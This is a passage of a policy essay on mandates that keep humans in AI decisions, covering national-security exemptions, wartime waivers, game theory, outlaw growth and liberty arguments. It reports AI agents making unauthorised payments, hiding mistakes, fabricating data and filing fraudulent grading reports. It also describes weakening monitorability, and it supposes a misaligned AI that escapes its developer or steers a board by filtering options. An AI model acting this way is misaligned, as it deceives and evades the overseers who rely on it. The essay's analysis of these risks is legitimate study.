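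The government could exempt loans to foreigners from the mandate, but a machine would then decide their applications. It could also subsidise exporters, although WTO rules generally prohibit export subsidies for goods. The EU's forced-labour ban covers exports too, with no allowance for competition abroad. Refusing such an allowance is easier to justify for forced labour than for a mandate that exists mainly to remove a competitive penalty.

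Armies don't sell to each other's citizens, so a government has no market to close to a military rival. It can't use tariffs to penalize an enemy for using drones whose targets no human approved.

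## Exceptions for national security and emergencies

Few governments will accept a rule requiring human decision-making that binds their own armies and intelligence services. They usually insist on a *carve-out*, which exempts certain actors or situations from the rule. But rivalry is strongest in security, so the carve-out lets states delegate to AI where keeping people in decisions would put them at the greatest disadvantage.

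### Who decides what counts as security

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as ministries. The Act's *Recital 24* gives two main reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a better framework for governing lethal force.

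The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own convention on AI, which the EU was the first party to ratify, in May 2026. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that the convention does not cover national defence. States must apply it to ordinary policing but need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with human-rights law.

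Police and border agencies get narrower exceptions, which differ in who can invoke them and who can object:

| Exception | Who decides that it applies | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: military and national security | At first, the supplier and the agency using the system | National authorities, the European Commission, and the EU's Court of Justice if a case reaches it |
| Council of Europe convention: national security | Each state, for itself | No court under the convention, though the European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints about violations of rights |
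| AI Act: police and border agencies skip the two-person check on biometric matches | EU or national lawmakers, if they consider the check disproportionate | Courts |
| AI Act: emergency use of a system before its official assessment | A national regulator, though police can start first if the threat is urgent | Other member states can object, and the Commission then decides |
| UK law: police skip the safeguards on automated decisions | The police force | A person must reconsider the decision; the data-protection regulator and courts can also step in |

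The broadest exceptions have the weakest review. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's national security exclusion conflicts with a 2020 ruling of the Court of Justice. The Court had held that states could escape EU law on national security grounds only for purely governmental activity that involves no private companies. The Court could therefore narrow the exclusion, but only once somebody brings a case, and people rarely know that a secret system has made a decision about them.

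The Court also distinguishes national security from public security, which the Act does cover. A threat to national security is serious and either present or foreseeable, while public security concerns the general, permanent risk of crime and disorder. Vogiatzoglou points out that a supplier can't apply this test when it sells a system, because a buyer might use the same software to look for a terrorist cell and later for shoplifters.

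The emergency procedure in the Act's *Article 46* is much stricter. A regulator may authorise a system before the paperwork is complete, for a limited period and for exceptional reasons such as protecting life, but only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, including the one on human oversight. The regulator must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If police have started using a system without permission and the regulator refuses it, they must stop at once and discard all the results.

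In Britain, police can skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting national security or avoiding obstruction of an inquiry. According to the government's guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Ministers can weaken this condition, because the statute's provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, let them specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

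### From the army to the police station

Suppose a company builds an intelligence agency a system that ranks travellers by how suspicious they look. The agency wants speed, so the company leaves out any way for an officer to see the reasons for a score or change it. A year later, the police borrow the system for a month to screen people at a football tournament.

Under Recital 24, the AI Act applies from the moment the police start using the system, even temporarily, and the police have to make sure that it complies. They can't add an override that the company never built, but they can pay for a redesign, give up the system, or describe the tournament as a matter of national security. A company that sells to both exempt and non-exempt customers from the start has to comply from the start, so selling to the exempt customer first is cheaper. An army can also use a civilian system outside the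 Act without changing it.

Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will build separate systems just to avoid the Act, because security agencies often depend on commercial suppliers and making two versions may not be profitable. This is plausible when oversight is a small burden. If human approval made a system ten times slower, an agency with a large budget might well pay for a version without it.

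### Munitions and the seventy-hour week

Governments have also suspended labour rules in wartime. When war broke out in 1914, Britain suspended its limits on working hours in factories making war material. According to *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014), men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, and some worked more than 100. In a survey from the first half of 1916, most of the 1,326 women and 58% of the boys aged 18 or under worked more than 60 hours a week.

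In September 1915, the government set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee to study the effects. In January 1916, the committee recommended at most 65 to 67 hours a week for men and 60 for women, girls and boys, arguing that this would not reduce output. The Home Office put the recommendations into an order in September 1916, about two years after the suspension began. In 1918, the committee concluded that even these hours were too long.

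Almost a century later, Pencavel reanalysed the committee's data. The main dataset has 122 weekly observations covering about 210 workers in four jobs. Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Someone who worked 70 hours produced about as much as someone who worked 56.

Working on Sundays cut weekly output by about 10% for the same number of hours. Pencavel estimates that a worker produced slightly more in six eight-hour days than in seven ten-hour days. His later paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), examines how a long week can also reduce the next week's output because workers have too little time to recover.

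These estimates come from few workers and include few weeks above 63 hours. They may understate the harm, because workers who had fallen ill from overwork were absent from the data. But they strongly suggest that the longest weeks, whose only purpose was to produce more shells, did not do so.

Britain also suspended its prewar ban on night work for women, which probably worked better. Factories could then use the same machines around the clock, and women who alternated between weeks of day and night shifts produced at least as much at night as during the day. If Britain had relaxed only this rule, it might have got most of the extra shells without the 70-hour weeks.

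A machine doesn't tire, so suspending a human-involvement mandate could bring larger gains than suspending limits on working hours. But a government could make the same mistake and assume that dropping a rule must improve results. The committee could check that assumption against British factory records. An army that stopped asking people to approve targets would need to keep similar records of its errors to learn whether it had gained anything.

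### Thirty-one months of waivers

In March 2020 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking, waived limits on driving hours for trucks carrying pandemic relief supplies. Lockridge (2020) reports in *FMCSA Extends COVID-19 Emergency Declaration for Trucking* that an extension that May was due to last only until mid-June. According to PrePass' *New FMCSA Hours-of-Service Data Muddled by COVID-19*, the agency issued nine declarations, and the waivers lasted until mid-October 2022. Each declaration had an expiry date, but the agency that issued it could keep renewing it.

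After almost two and a half years and thousands of trips, the agency knew of only two crashes under the waiver, neither with major injuries, according to Land Line's *FMCSA reports two crashes under emergency declaration since March 2020*. This count included only crashes that somebody had reported as connected to the waiver. The agency's report to Congress, *Effects of HOS Regulations* (2023), found no significant change in overall crash rates, but the pandemic had disrupted traffic and the hours rules had changed permanently in the same period. Overdrive's *FMCSA to Congress* adds that the data did not distinguish drivers who used the waiver from those who didn't.

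Many eligible companies chose not to use the waiver, Lockridge reports, so it did not force everyone into longer hours. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the agency later proposed shorter automatic waivers for regional emergencies that would lift only the limits on driving hours. The agency could have required companies to register each trip under the waiver, which would have shown whether those trips were more dangerous.

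### Leaving the landmine treaty

A state that finds a treaty's exceptions too narrow can withdraw from it. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines and has no exception for war. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

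All five states that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty cited the threat from Russia, which never joined it. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", quoted in JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). Some military evidence supported them. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes how dense Russian minefields helped to blunt Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) objects that leaving needlessly puts civilians at risk. Mines can kill people long after a war, and even those designed to self-destruct sometimes fail to.

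The treaty's exit clause probably hastened the departures. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. This rule was meant to hold states to the ban in wartime. Ukraine, which was using mines and could not leave, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. Delval and Rogers argue that Russia's neighbours saw Ukraine's difficulty and left while they were at peace and could lawfully do so.

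### The case for broad exceptions

The exits support the view that a rule with generous exceptions may last longer than a strict one. If the treaty had let a state under invasion use mines on its own territory, the five states that left might have stayed and kept no stockpiles unless they were invaded. But the treaty exists to stop armies using mines in war, so this exception would have removed much of its value.

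Governments also can't list every emergency in advance, and a minister who has to break the law to save lives may find it easier to do so again. Judges may lack the secret intelligence needed to assess a threat, and publishing a suspension can reveal to an enemy where defences are weak.

A broad exception weakens a mandate more if the exempt organizations compete with those still bound by it. A mandate on lending loses very little if intelligence agencies may delegate their decisions, because they don't compete with banks for borrowers. If refusing that exception would keep the law from passing, a legislature should probably grant it. The same exception to a rule on weapons would leave almost nothing for the rule to cover.

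ECNL (2023), a group that works on civil-society law, rejects blanket exemptions. It notes that human-rights treaties apply to national security but let states restrict many rights to protect it, if the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A mandate could follow this model by letting security agencies depart from its rules when they have good reason, as long as they justify the departure to someone.

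### Two states that each expect the worst

Suppose two rival states have agreed that a person must approve every military strike, and that either may suspend the rule in an emergency. They are in a stag hunt, because automated forces might start a war by mistake, but being the only one to keep the rule would be disastrous. One state's payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival suspends it |
|---|---|---|
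| **Keep the rule** | 10 | 0 |
| **Suspend it** | 8 | 6 |

If p is the chance that the rival suspends, keeping the rule is worth 10(1 − p) and suspending it is worth 8(1 − p) + 6p. Keeping it is better only if p is below one quarter. Two states that each see a 30% chance of the other suspending will therefore both suspend, and each will get 6 instead of the 10 it would have got if both had kept the rule. Each will also take the other's suspension as evidence that it was right to suspend.

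A narrow trigger helps if it requires a specific event to have already happened. "A threat to national security" would let both states suspend the mandate out of fear, as would "urgent military need", which lets the Pentagon waive its reviews of autonomous weapons. If the trigger were an attack, or proof that the rival had already suspended the mandate, neither state would be allowed to go first. The AI Act's *Recital 33* takes a similar approach to police use of live facial recognition, allowing it only in an exhaustive list of situations, such as a search for a missing person.

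Publication helps if each state can respond before it suffers much harm. If early warning raised a state's payoff from 0 to 5 when it keeps the rule and its rival does not, the state would keep the rule as long as p was below two thirds. But a state can change its software in secret within minutes, and an announcement could alarm a rival that had been willing to wait. Inspectors or a required notice period would be more useful than a notice published afterwards.

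**Automatic expiry** alone does little here. After 30 days, a state that expects its rival to renew will compare 0 with 6 and renew too. To prevent this, both suspensions would have to end on the same day, and there would have to be a way to check that they had. Expiry works better against a government that renews only because the exemption is convenient, provided that a legislature has to vote on each renewal.

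A court can expose a false emergency, such as police calling a football tournament a threat to the nation. But courts can't stop rivals from each suspending the rule because the other has, since each side's court would correctly find that its rival had suspended it.

**Restoration duties** require a state to prepare for the rule's return. It could have people review the decisions its machines made while the rule was suspended, as British police must, though a review cannot undo a strike. It could also keep its officers trained and leave the approval step in its software. Otherwise, when the rival is ready to restore the rule, the state may have nobody left who can approve decisions.

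## Outlaws and misaligned AI

Some actors don't need an exemption from a mandate, because inspectors can't find or fine them. A gang that uses AI to sell fake loans won't hire officers to approve each one. An AI system that has escaped its developer and runs on rented computers isn't acting for any person or company that a court could punish. A mandate can also fail inside an organisation that obeys it, if people make every decision using information prepared by a misaligned AI.

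The gang and the escaped AI give opponents of mandates a simple argument:

1. A mandate slows down those who obey it.
2. Some people and some AI systems won't obey it.
3. Those who grow faster end up with more power.

If all three are true, a mandate gradually moves power to whoever cares least about the law. The people who wanted human decisions could then end up with less influence than if they had delegated.

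### How soon outlaws could catch up

Suppose those who keep the rule hold 95% of the world's resources and grow 3% a year, while outlaws hold 5% and grow 10%. The two are level after t years if 95 × 1.03ᵗ = 5 × 1.10ᵗ, which gives

t = ln 19 / ln(1.10/1.03),

or about 45 years. If the outlaws grow 30% a year, they catch up in about 13. The table also shows what happens if they start with only 1%, and how much the majority would have to seize from them at the end of each year to stop them gaining ground.

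| Outlaws' yearly growth | Years to catch up from 5% | Years to catch up from 1% | Yearly seizure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 70 | 6% of their resources |
| 30% | 13 | 20 | 21% of their resources |

Outlaws who start with a 1% share instead of 5% need only about 50% longer to catch up, so growth rates matter more than starting shares. The difference in growth rates depends on how much the mandate covers. If it reserves only a few kinds of decisions for people, and those who obey it grow 9% a year while outlaws grow 10%, outlaws who start with 5% take more than 300 years to catch up.

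The example also makes favourable assumptions about the outlaws. Five per cent of the world's resources is more than Germany's share of world output, so the calculation fits a rogue state better than a gang. Most outlaws can't easily borrow from a bank, sue a supplier who cheats them or build a data centre openly.

Almost every law slows down those who obey it. Tax evaders keep money that honest firms pay in tax, yet they haven't taken over the economy. One reason is that a large criminal business has many employees who could report it, though it will need fewer employees as AI does more of their work.

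### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

The catch-up calculation assumes that the majority leaves the outlaws alone. As Christiano notes, a majority that refuses on moral grounds to copy a rival's strategy might still agree to suppress that rival.

Suppression doesn't have to be complete. In the example, the majority only has to seize 6% of the outlaws' resources a year, or 21% if those resources grow quickly. Partial suppression works against a slow build-up of wealth, but much less well against outlaws who could kill millions of people at once, because stopping four in five such attacks would still be a failure.

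The majority also has to detect the outlaws, and events in 2026 suggest that this is hard. OpenAI has published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, including one that made an unauthorised payment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June and that the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. OpenAI publishes these cases voluntarily, so they don't show how often agents misbehave. But OpenAI was looking for misbehaviour by its own agents, and a government looking for an AI that nobody admits to running would have less information.

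The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests in real time.

Monitoring may be getting less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties of AI models that let people catch an agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than expected. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, likewise argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

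Once the majority has found the outlaws, it needs enough force to stop them. It starts with 19 times their resources, and if the outlaws' resources grow 10% a year, it still holds about 84% of the total after 20 years, so it has time to act. But a group with few resources can still be hard to stop. Christiano notes that an AI could threaten to kill people, who are more fragile than it is and might have no equivalent threat to make in return. A rogue state with nuclear weapons is similarly hard to suppress, even if its economy is small.

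Governments could also try to stop outlaws from getting the best AI, but they would not gain much time. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the model's internal numbers, or weights, so other organisations can run and modify it themselves (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best open-weight model on 3 December was as capable as the best publicly available closed model had been 93 days earlier. In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Developers may have had equally good private models for longer, so outlaws could be somewhat further behind the leading companies.

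A lag of a few months gives defenders time to fix the flaws that a new model can find, but it does little to offset the advantage of ignoring a mandate. A gang with a three-month-old model and nobody to wait for will probably still act faster than a bank with the newest model and an officer who has to approve each step.

### Should defenders be exempt?

Suppose an attack on a bank starts with one infected computer, and the number of infected computers doubles every minute. If a security officer takes ten minutes to approve a response, 1,024 computers will be infected by then. An AI that could disconnect machines without approval might have stopped the attack when only two were infected.

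Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading AI model can carry out every stage of an attack on a real network, and calls for defences that work at machine speed. Booz Allen is a contractor with a commercial stake in this conclusion, but other evidence also suggests that attackers are getting faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical software flaws in October that strained the people who respond to attacks.

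Defenders therefore probably need some exemption from a mandate. In lending, an exemption would do little to weaken the mandate, since the speed of a bank's security team rarely affects which bank borrowers choose. An exemption for military defence is much more damaging, because armies can describe most weapons as defensive. Defence is hard to separate from attack in cybersecurity too. In its report, Booz Allen asks the United States to speed up AI for both.

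A legislature could let AI act alone when a person can easily undo the result, such as by reconnecting a computer or releasing a payment an hour later, but require a person to approve anything that damages someone else's systems. The exemption would need limits, because mistaken disconnections would annoy customers and could do real harm in a hospital.

Exempting defenders also gives more power to AI that may be misaligned. An AI security system needs wide access to an organisation's computers, and nobody approves its actions before they take effect. A bank that installs one to keep out criminals has to trust that system more than it trusts the AI that prepares its loan files.

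### How much control is too much?

Some rivals, such as the locust-like agents that Carlsmith imagines, will never agree to a common rule. A majority would have to keep such agents from arising or from growing strong enough to matter. Carlsmith considers limits on military build-up, technical progress and even reproduction, and finds them frightening. He compares a government that imposed them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

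Carlsmith also doubts that such control is possible. The controllers would need to foresee threats long in advance, prevent conflicts among themselves and stop their own values from drifting, all without preventing society from changing. He thinks people who favour control should judge it by its likely result, not by the perfect version they tend to imagine. In his view, that result might be a tyranny, or something like the old guilds that kept newcomers out of a trade.

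How much control a majority needs depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, the majority may have to find every outlaw, whereas easier defence would let most people guard what they have and ignore many outlaws. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence will mostly have the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimates that leaving locust-like agents alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence.

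A mandate on lending doesn't need this kind of control. The police already look for people who sell fake loans, and a gang that delegates to AI is a problem whether or not honest lenders employ loan officers. The danger Carlsmith describes is much greater under a rule that no AI anywhere may act without a person's approval, since enforcing it could mean watching every computer.

### When the AI chooses what people see

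A misaligned AI inside a compliant organisation can influence the decisions people make there, so it doesn't have to compete with compliant organisations the way outlaws do.

Suppose the law requires a lender's board to choose the company that runs its payments. The board receives 40 bids, and an AI reduces them to three and summarises each. The directors read the summaries carefully, argue for an hour and pick one. If the AI is misaligned and is seeking more access to the lender's systems, it may have listed only bids that would give it that access, so it would benefit whichever one the board chose.

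The arrangement would pass the test by Chiodo and colleagues, because the board's answer changes the result. The problem also differs from that of reviewers who defer to a machine, because even directors who are alert, independent and well paid for good judgement can't choose a bid they never saw.

Some AI systems have already given false evidence to people who relied on them. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of concerning behaviour. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says these included attempts to hide mistakes and make up data during training or evaluation. Forlini reports a later case in which an AI that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. These cases are a reason not to assume that the file in front of a decision-maker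 is truthful, though they don't prove that an AI has steered a board towards a long-term aim of its own.

Governments have long had to oversee experts who know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law, which governs public agencies. American courts often can't tell whether an agency has made the right technical decision, so they check whether it considered all the evidence in the record and gave its true reasons. Caputo suggests similar duties for AI. For example, an AI might research a safety threshold, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result.

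These duties would help the lender's board if the record included all 40 bids and the reasons for rejecting 37. Checking that the reasons are true is harder. Caputo hoped that tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning might eventually give a better guarantee than courts get from human officials. Taylor and colleagues' findings make this less likely for now, at least for tools that depend on reading what a model writes as it works.

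The board could also examine some of the rejected bids itself. Suppose four of the 37 are clearly better than anything on the shortlist. If the directors draw five of the 37 at random, they have about a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the four. Over four such decisions, the chance of catching the AI at least once rises to about 91%. Someone other than the AI has to draw the sample, and the directors need enough time to read the original bids.

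A second AI could make its own shortlist, but it might leave out the same bids. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether AI safety techniques fail independently or together. If two models were trained on similar data with similar methods, their agreement would give the board less assurance than it seems to. A loan officer who calls an applicant, or a director who visits a bidder, gets information that neither AI selected.

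### Laws for agents, operators and chips

Other rules could cover some of what a mandate misses. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose *law-following AI*, agents that obey the law even if the people they work for tell them to break it. If a mandate reserved loan decisions for officers, such an agent would refuse to make them, and a lender that wanted to evade the mandate would have to find a different AI. An agent that escaped its developer would also obey the law, if the design still worked.

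However, a developer that can't reliably get an AI to pursue its owner's aims may not be able to get it to obey the law either. Outlaws can also modify open-weight models to suit themselves. And an agent that obeyed every law would help an oppressive government enforce its worst ones, so someone would have to decide which laws the agent should obey.

Governments could also make operators liable for what their agents do. A lender that had to pay for any damage its AI caused would have a reason to watch it closely, even if no mandate required human approval. If companies that rent out computers shared the liability, they might start checking who their customers were. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A court that can't find out why an agent acted will struggle to decide whether its operator was careless. The law could make operators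 pay regardless of fault, but courts still couldn't collect from a gang that nobody can find.

Controls on computing hardware have the best chance of reaching outlaws, because large AI models need many specialised chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An agreement between those two governments would cover about four-fifths of that computing power, while American rules alone would leave out the Chinese data centres.

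A rule that covered only new chips could still soon apply to most of the world's AI computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues and few old chips go out of use, chips added from now on will make up about 60% of total capacity after one year and 84% after two. A government that registered every new chip would then know where most of the capacity was, but it would be much less likely to find a gang that needed only a few hundred old chips.

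## The liberty objection

Inspections and chip registers can make a mandate easier to enforce, but they don't show that a government is entitled to impose one. Someone who trusts a machine more than a loan officer may ask why other people's preference for the officer should bind them. The argument goes:

1. How to decide one's own affairs is one's own choice.
2. Choosing an AI to decide them is one way of exercising that choice.
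3. Doing so wrongs nobody else.
4. The law may forbid only what wrongs somebody, so it may not forbid people to delegate to AI.

### Whose affairs?

Mill defended something close to this in *On Liberty*, arguing that people answer to society only for conduct that harms the interests of others. But he added that nobody should be free "to do as he likes in acting for another". His main example was a father who treats his children's education as his own business. Delegating a decision to AI also raises the question of whose business that decision is.

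A patient who prefers an AI diagnosis is making a choice about their own body, and most of the consequences fall on them. Mill thought a passer-by could pull someone back from a bridge they didn't know was unsafe, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge was only risky, he thought the passer-by could warn the person but not stop them. By this reasoning, a government could require a clinic to publish its AI's error rate, but it couldn't require the patient to see a doctor. An infectious disease would be different, because a wrong diagnosis could endanger other people.

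Handing savings over to an AI is also mostly the investor's own affair. It is less so if the AI votes the investor's shares, since those votes help decide who runs a company and what happens to its staff.

The liberty objection is strongest for a disabled person who relies on an AI agent. Suppose a woman who can move only her eyes has an agent that answers messages, orders food and fills in forms. If it makes 60 small decisions a day and she needs two minutes to approve each, a rule requiring her approval would take up two hours of her day. If a carer approved them for her, the rule would give another person control over her life. Exempting her would hardly weaken a mandate, because she isn't competing with anyone.

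The liberty objection is much weaker for an employer that lets AI dismiss staff, unless the staff freely agreed to let a machine decide. The employer may say that it is free to choose who works for it, but a dismissal also affects whether somebody else can pay the rent.

A lender is closer to the employer than to the patient, because its decisions determine what applicants can do with their lives. Mill called trade "a social act" and thought that limits on it raised a question of liberty mainly when they stopped people from buying something, in which case the complaint belonged to the buyer, not the seller. So the best liberty complaint against a mandate on lending comes from borrowers who want a machine to decide. Some have good reasons. The legal scholar Aziz Huq mentions in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because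 they didn't feel judged. People who are ashamed of their debts may feel the same way about a loan officer.

It also matters whether the law restricts a person or a firm. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that individuals have rights that nobody may violate for a greater social good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces these rights to the fact that each person has a separate life to lead and ends of their own. A bank has no such life, and although its shareholders do, Mill observed in his *Principles* that shareholders in large companies leave the management to directors and hardly ever remove them. If the law makes a bank use loan officers, its shareholders may lose money but little control over their own lives. The same requirement would take more control from a moneylender who lends personal savings and wants software to choose the borrowers.

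### Choosing an agent and keeping the power to dismiss it

Letting someone else decide can be a way of running one's own life. The US Constitution gives criminal defendants a right to a lawyer, and most let the lawyer speak for them. Huq concludes that the free choice of an agent is what matters here, not taking part in person. Choosing an AI could be an exercise of freedom in the same way. It is not an exercise of freedom if people don't know that a machine is deciding or have no real alternative, and it may not be if the AI is misaligned.

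Mill made an exception for people who give up their freedom altogether. He thought the law should refuse to recognise a contract to sell oneself into slavery, because we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and this choice ends it. Most delegation to AI is different because people can reverse it. An investor, for example, can usually cancel the service next month. In the *Principles*, Mill also wanted the law to be wary of long engagements that can't be revoked, because people judge their interests best from present experience. A government could therefore refuse to enforce a contract that gave an AI permanent control of someone's money, or make such arrangements lapse each year unless the customer renewed them.

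The right to take a decision back may be of little use in practice, though. After ten years of leaving everything to an AI, the investor may be unable to tell whether it is doing well. A lender can rehire loan officers only if somebody still trains them. Any one lender could reverse its decision to delegate while others still employ officers, but perhaps not once every lender has delegated. This is a good reason to keep some people trained and in practice, but a weaker reason to forbid delegation.

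### When does competitive pressure become a wrong?

The owners of the first lender can say that other people's delegation does harm them, by making it harder to keep their loan officers. But all competition has effects like this. A baker who opens a better shop takes customers from the old one without wronging its owner. Mill pointed out that whoever wins a job or does well in a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. He thought society should intervene only against fraud, treachery or force. A lender commits fraud if it advertises human decisions and secretly uses AI, but not if it uses AI openly.

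Mill tolerated these losses because he thought competition serves the general interest. In the two-lender game, each lender is 2 worse off when both delegate than when neither does, a loss of 4 in all. If quicker answers are worth more than 4 to borrowers, competition has served the general interest, as Mill expected. If they are worth less, the pressure has gone wrong and his reason for tolerating the losses no longer applies, even though neither lender has cheated anyone.

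The pressure is also closer to a wrong if it takes away something people have a claim to. Citizens have a claim to some say in how their country is run, though nobody has a claim to a share of the loan market. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, delegation across a whole economy could leave citizens very little say. No single firm would cause this, but governments already regulate harms that no one person causes, such as smog from car exhausts. The argument is strongest for decisions that affect political power, such as those of officials and armies, and is hard to extend to every car loan.

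Some people may dislike machines deciding other people's loans. Nozick would give that dislike no weight. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he objects to holding someone back to spare others envy, and compares it to forbidding mixed-race couples to hold hands because other people are unhappy knowing that they do. If he is right, the v in the two-lender game should include only what each owner would give up to have people make the decisions at their own firm.

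### People who never shared the wish

Supporters of a mandate can reply that it carries out people's own wishes, as in Mill's argument for a nine-hour day. If both lenders value human decisions at 3, each gives up its freedom to delegate and gets the other's restraint in return. Nozick could accept this if everyone agreed to it, since people can waive their rights, as boxers do when they enter a match.

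But a law also binds those who never agreed, such as a second lender whose owners don't care who decides. The first lender may gain more from the mandate than the second loses, but Nozick denies that one person's gain can outweigh another's loss. In his view, the law would use the second lender's owners to benefit the first's.

Another of Mill's examples has the same weakness. He supported a plan to put a high price on land in new colonies, so that labourers would work for wages for some years before buying farms. He argued that each settler would gain by waiting if the others waited too. But a labourer who wanted a farm at once, and didn't mind living in a poorer colony, would have been worse off under the plan. In their work on long hours, Kovvali and Masur likewise accept that many Americans may want to work that much.

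The winners could compensate the losers, which would come close to getting their consent. Mill suggests a different test in the *Principles*. He puts the burden of proof on those who want a prohibition, and thinks a prohibition is hardly ever justified unless people of ordinary good intentions believe, or could come to believe, that they ought not to want what it forbids. Many people could probably accept this about letting a machine decide whom to imprison, but far fewer would accept it about letting one decide who gets a car loan.

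### Freedom of contract in court

American judges once turned much of the liberty objection into constitutional law. New York limited bakery workers to 10 hours a day and 60 a week, and fined a bakery owner in Utica $50 for breaking the limit a second time. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the limit down 5 to 4 in *Lochner v. New York* (1905).

Justice Peckham wrote for the majority that the right to buy and sell labour is part of the liberty the Constitution protects. A state could restrict it to protect health, safety, morals or the general welfare, but he thought bakers could look after themselves and that their trade was not especially unhealthy. He also suspected that health was a pretext. He warned that if this law stood, legislatures could also limit the hours of bank clerks, lawyers and doctors.

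Justice Harlan, joined by two others, cited evidence that flour dust and night work made bakers ill and that few lived much past fifty. He added that New York may have believed workers had less bargaining power than employers, so they often had to accept whatever hours they were offered. Since reasonable people could disagree about the law, he would have upheld it. Justice Holmes, dissenting separately, said that school laws and the Post Office already restrict people's liberty to do as they like, and that the Constitution "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", a Victorian defence of laissez-faire.

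Peckham would probably uphold a mandate on lending only with proof that loan officers protect the public from some real danger, and the lenders' own wish for a common rule would not be enough. Harlan would ask only for reasonable evidence, and Holmes would mostly defer to the majority. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lochner v. New York (1905)*, the Court's protection of business freedom lasted until *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* in 1937. Freedom of contract is therefore unlikely to stop an American mandate in court today, but that doesn't make the mandate fair.

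Epstein still defends the majority. According to him, union bakeries used one shift to bake the bread and another to pack it, and neither worked more than ten hours. In non-union bakeries, the same workers baked at night, slept on the premises and packed the loaves when they woke. The law barely affected the union bakeries but made their rivals' way of working illegal, so Epstein considers it paternalist, anticompetitive or both. A mandate on lending would likewise outlaw the method of the second lender, which decides without loan officers. His criticism applies if that lender's owners are happy with their method, but not if they adopted it only to keep up with competitors.

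Epstein also says that the bakers approved of the arrangement. Harlan's point about unequal footing casts doubt on that approval, because people with few other options will accept many arrangements. The same doubt applies to staff who sign a contract that lets an AI dismiss them.

### When the human decides worse

A mandate can also harm people who had no say in it. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgement, which found such pipes far less often. He also cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that replacing judges' release decisions with machine-led ones could cut the share of repeat offenders from 20% to 10%. If a mandate kept those decisions with judges, victims would be harmed because other people wanted a human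 to decide. Some researchers doubt that anyone can predict an individual's violence. But where the machine is better, the objection that delegation wrongs nobody becomes the stronger objection that a mandate wrongs the people it harms.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply that human failings don't by themselves justify using machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This reply is more persuasive for sentencing than for decisions about pipes. Even in sentencing, a supporter of human judges has to say how many extra crimes they would accept for the sake of those considerations.

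Huq tests four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and finds none of them sufficient:

- **Accuracy.** On tasks that both can do, machines often make fewer mistakes.
- **Being heard.** The law often lets other people speak for us, so it doesn't treat personal involvement as essential.
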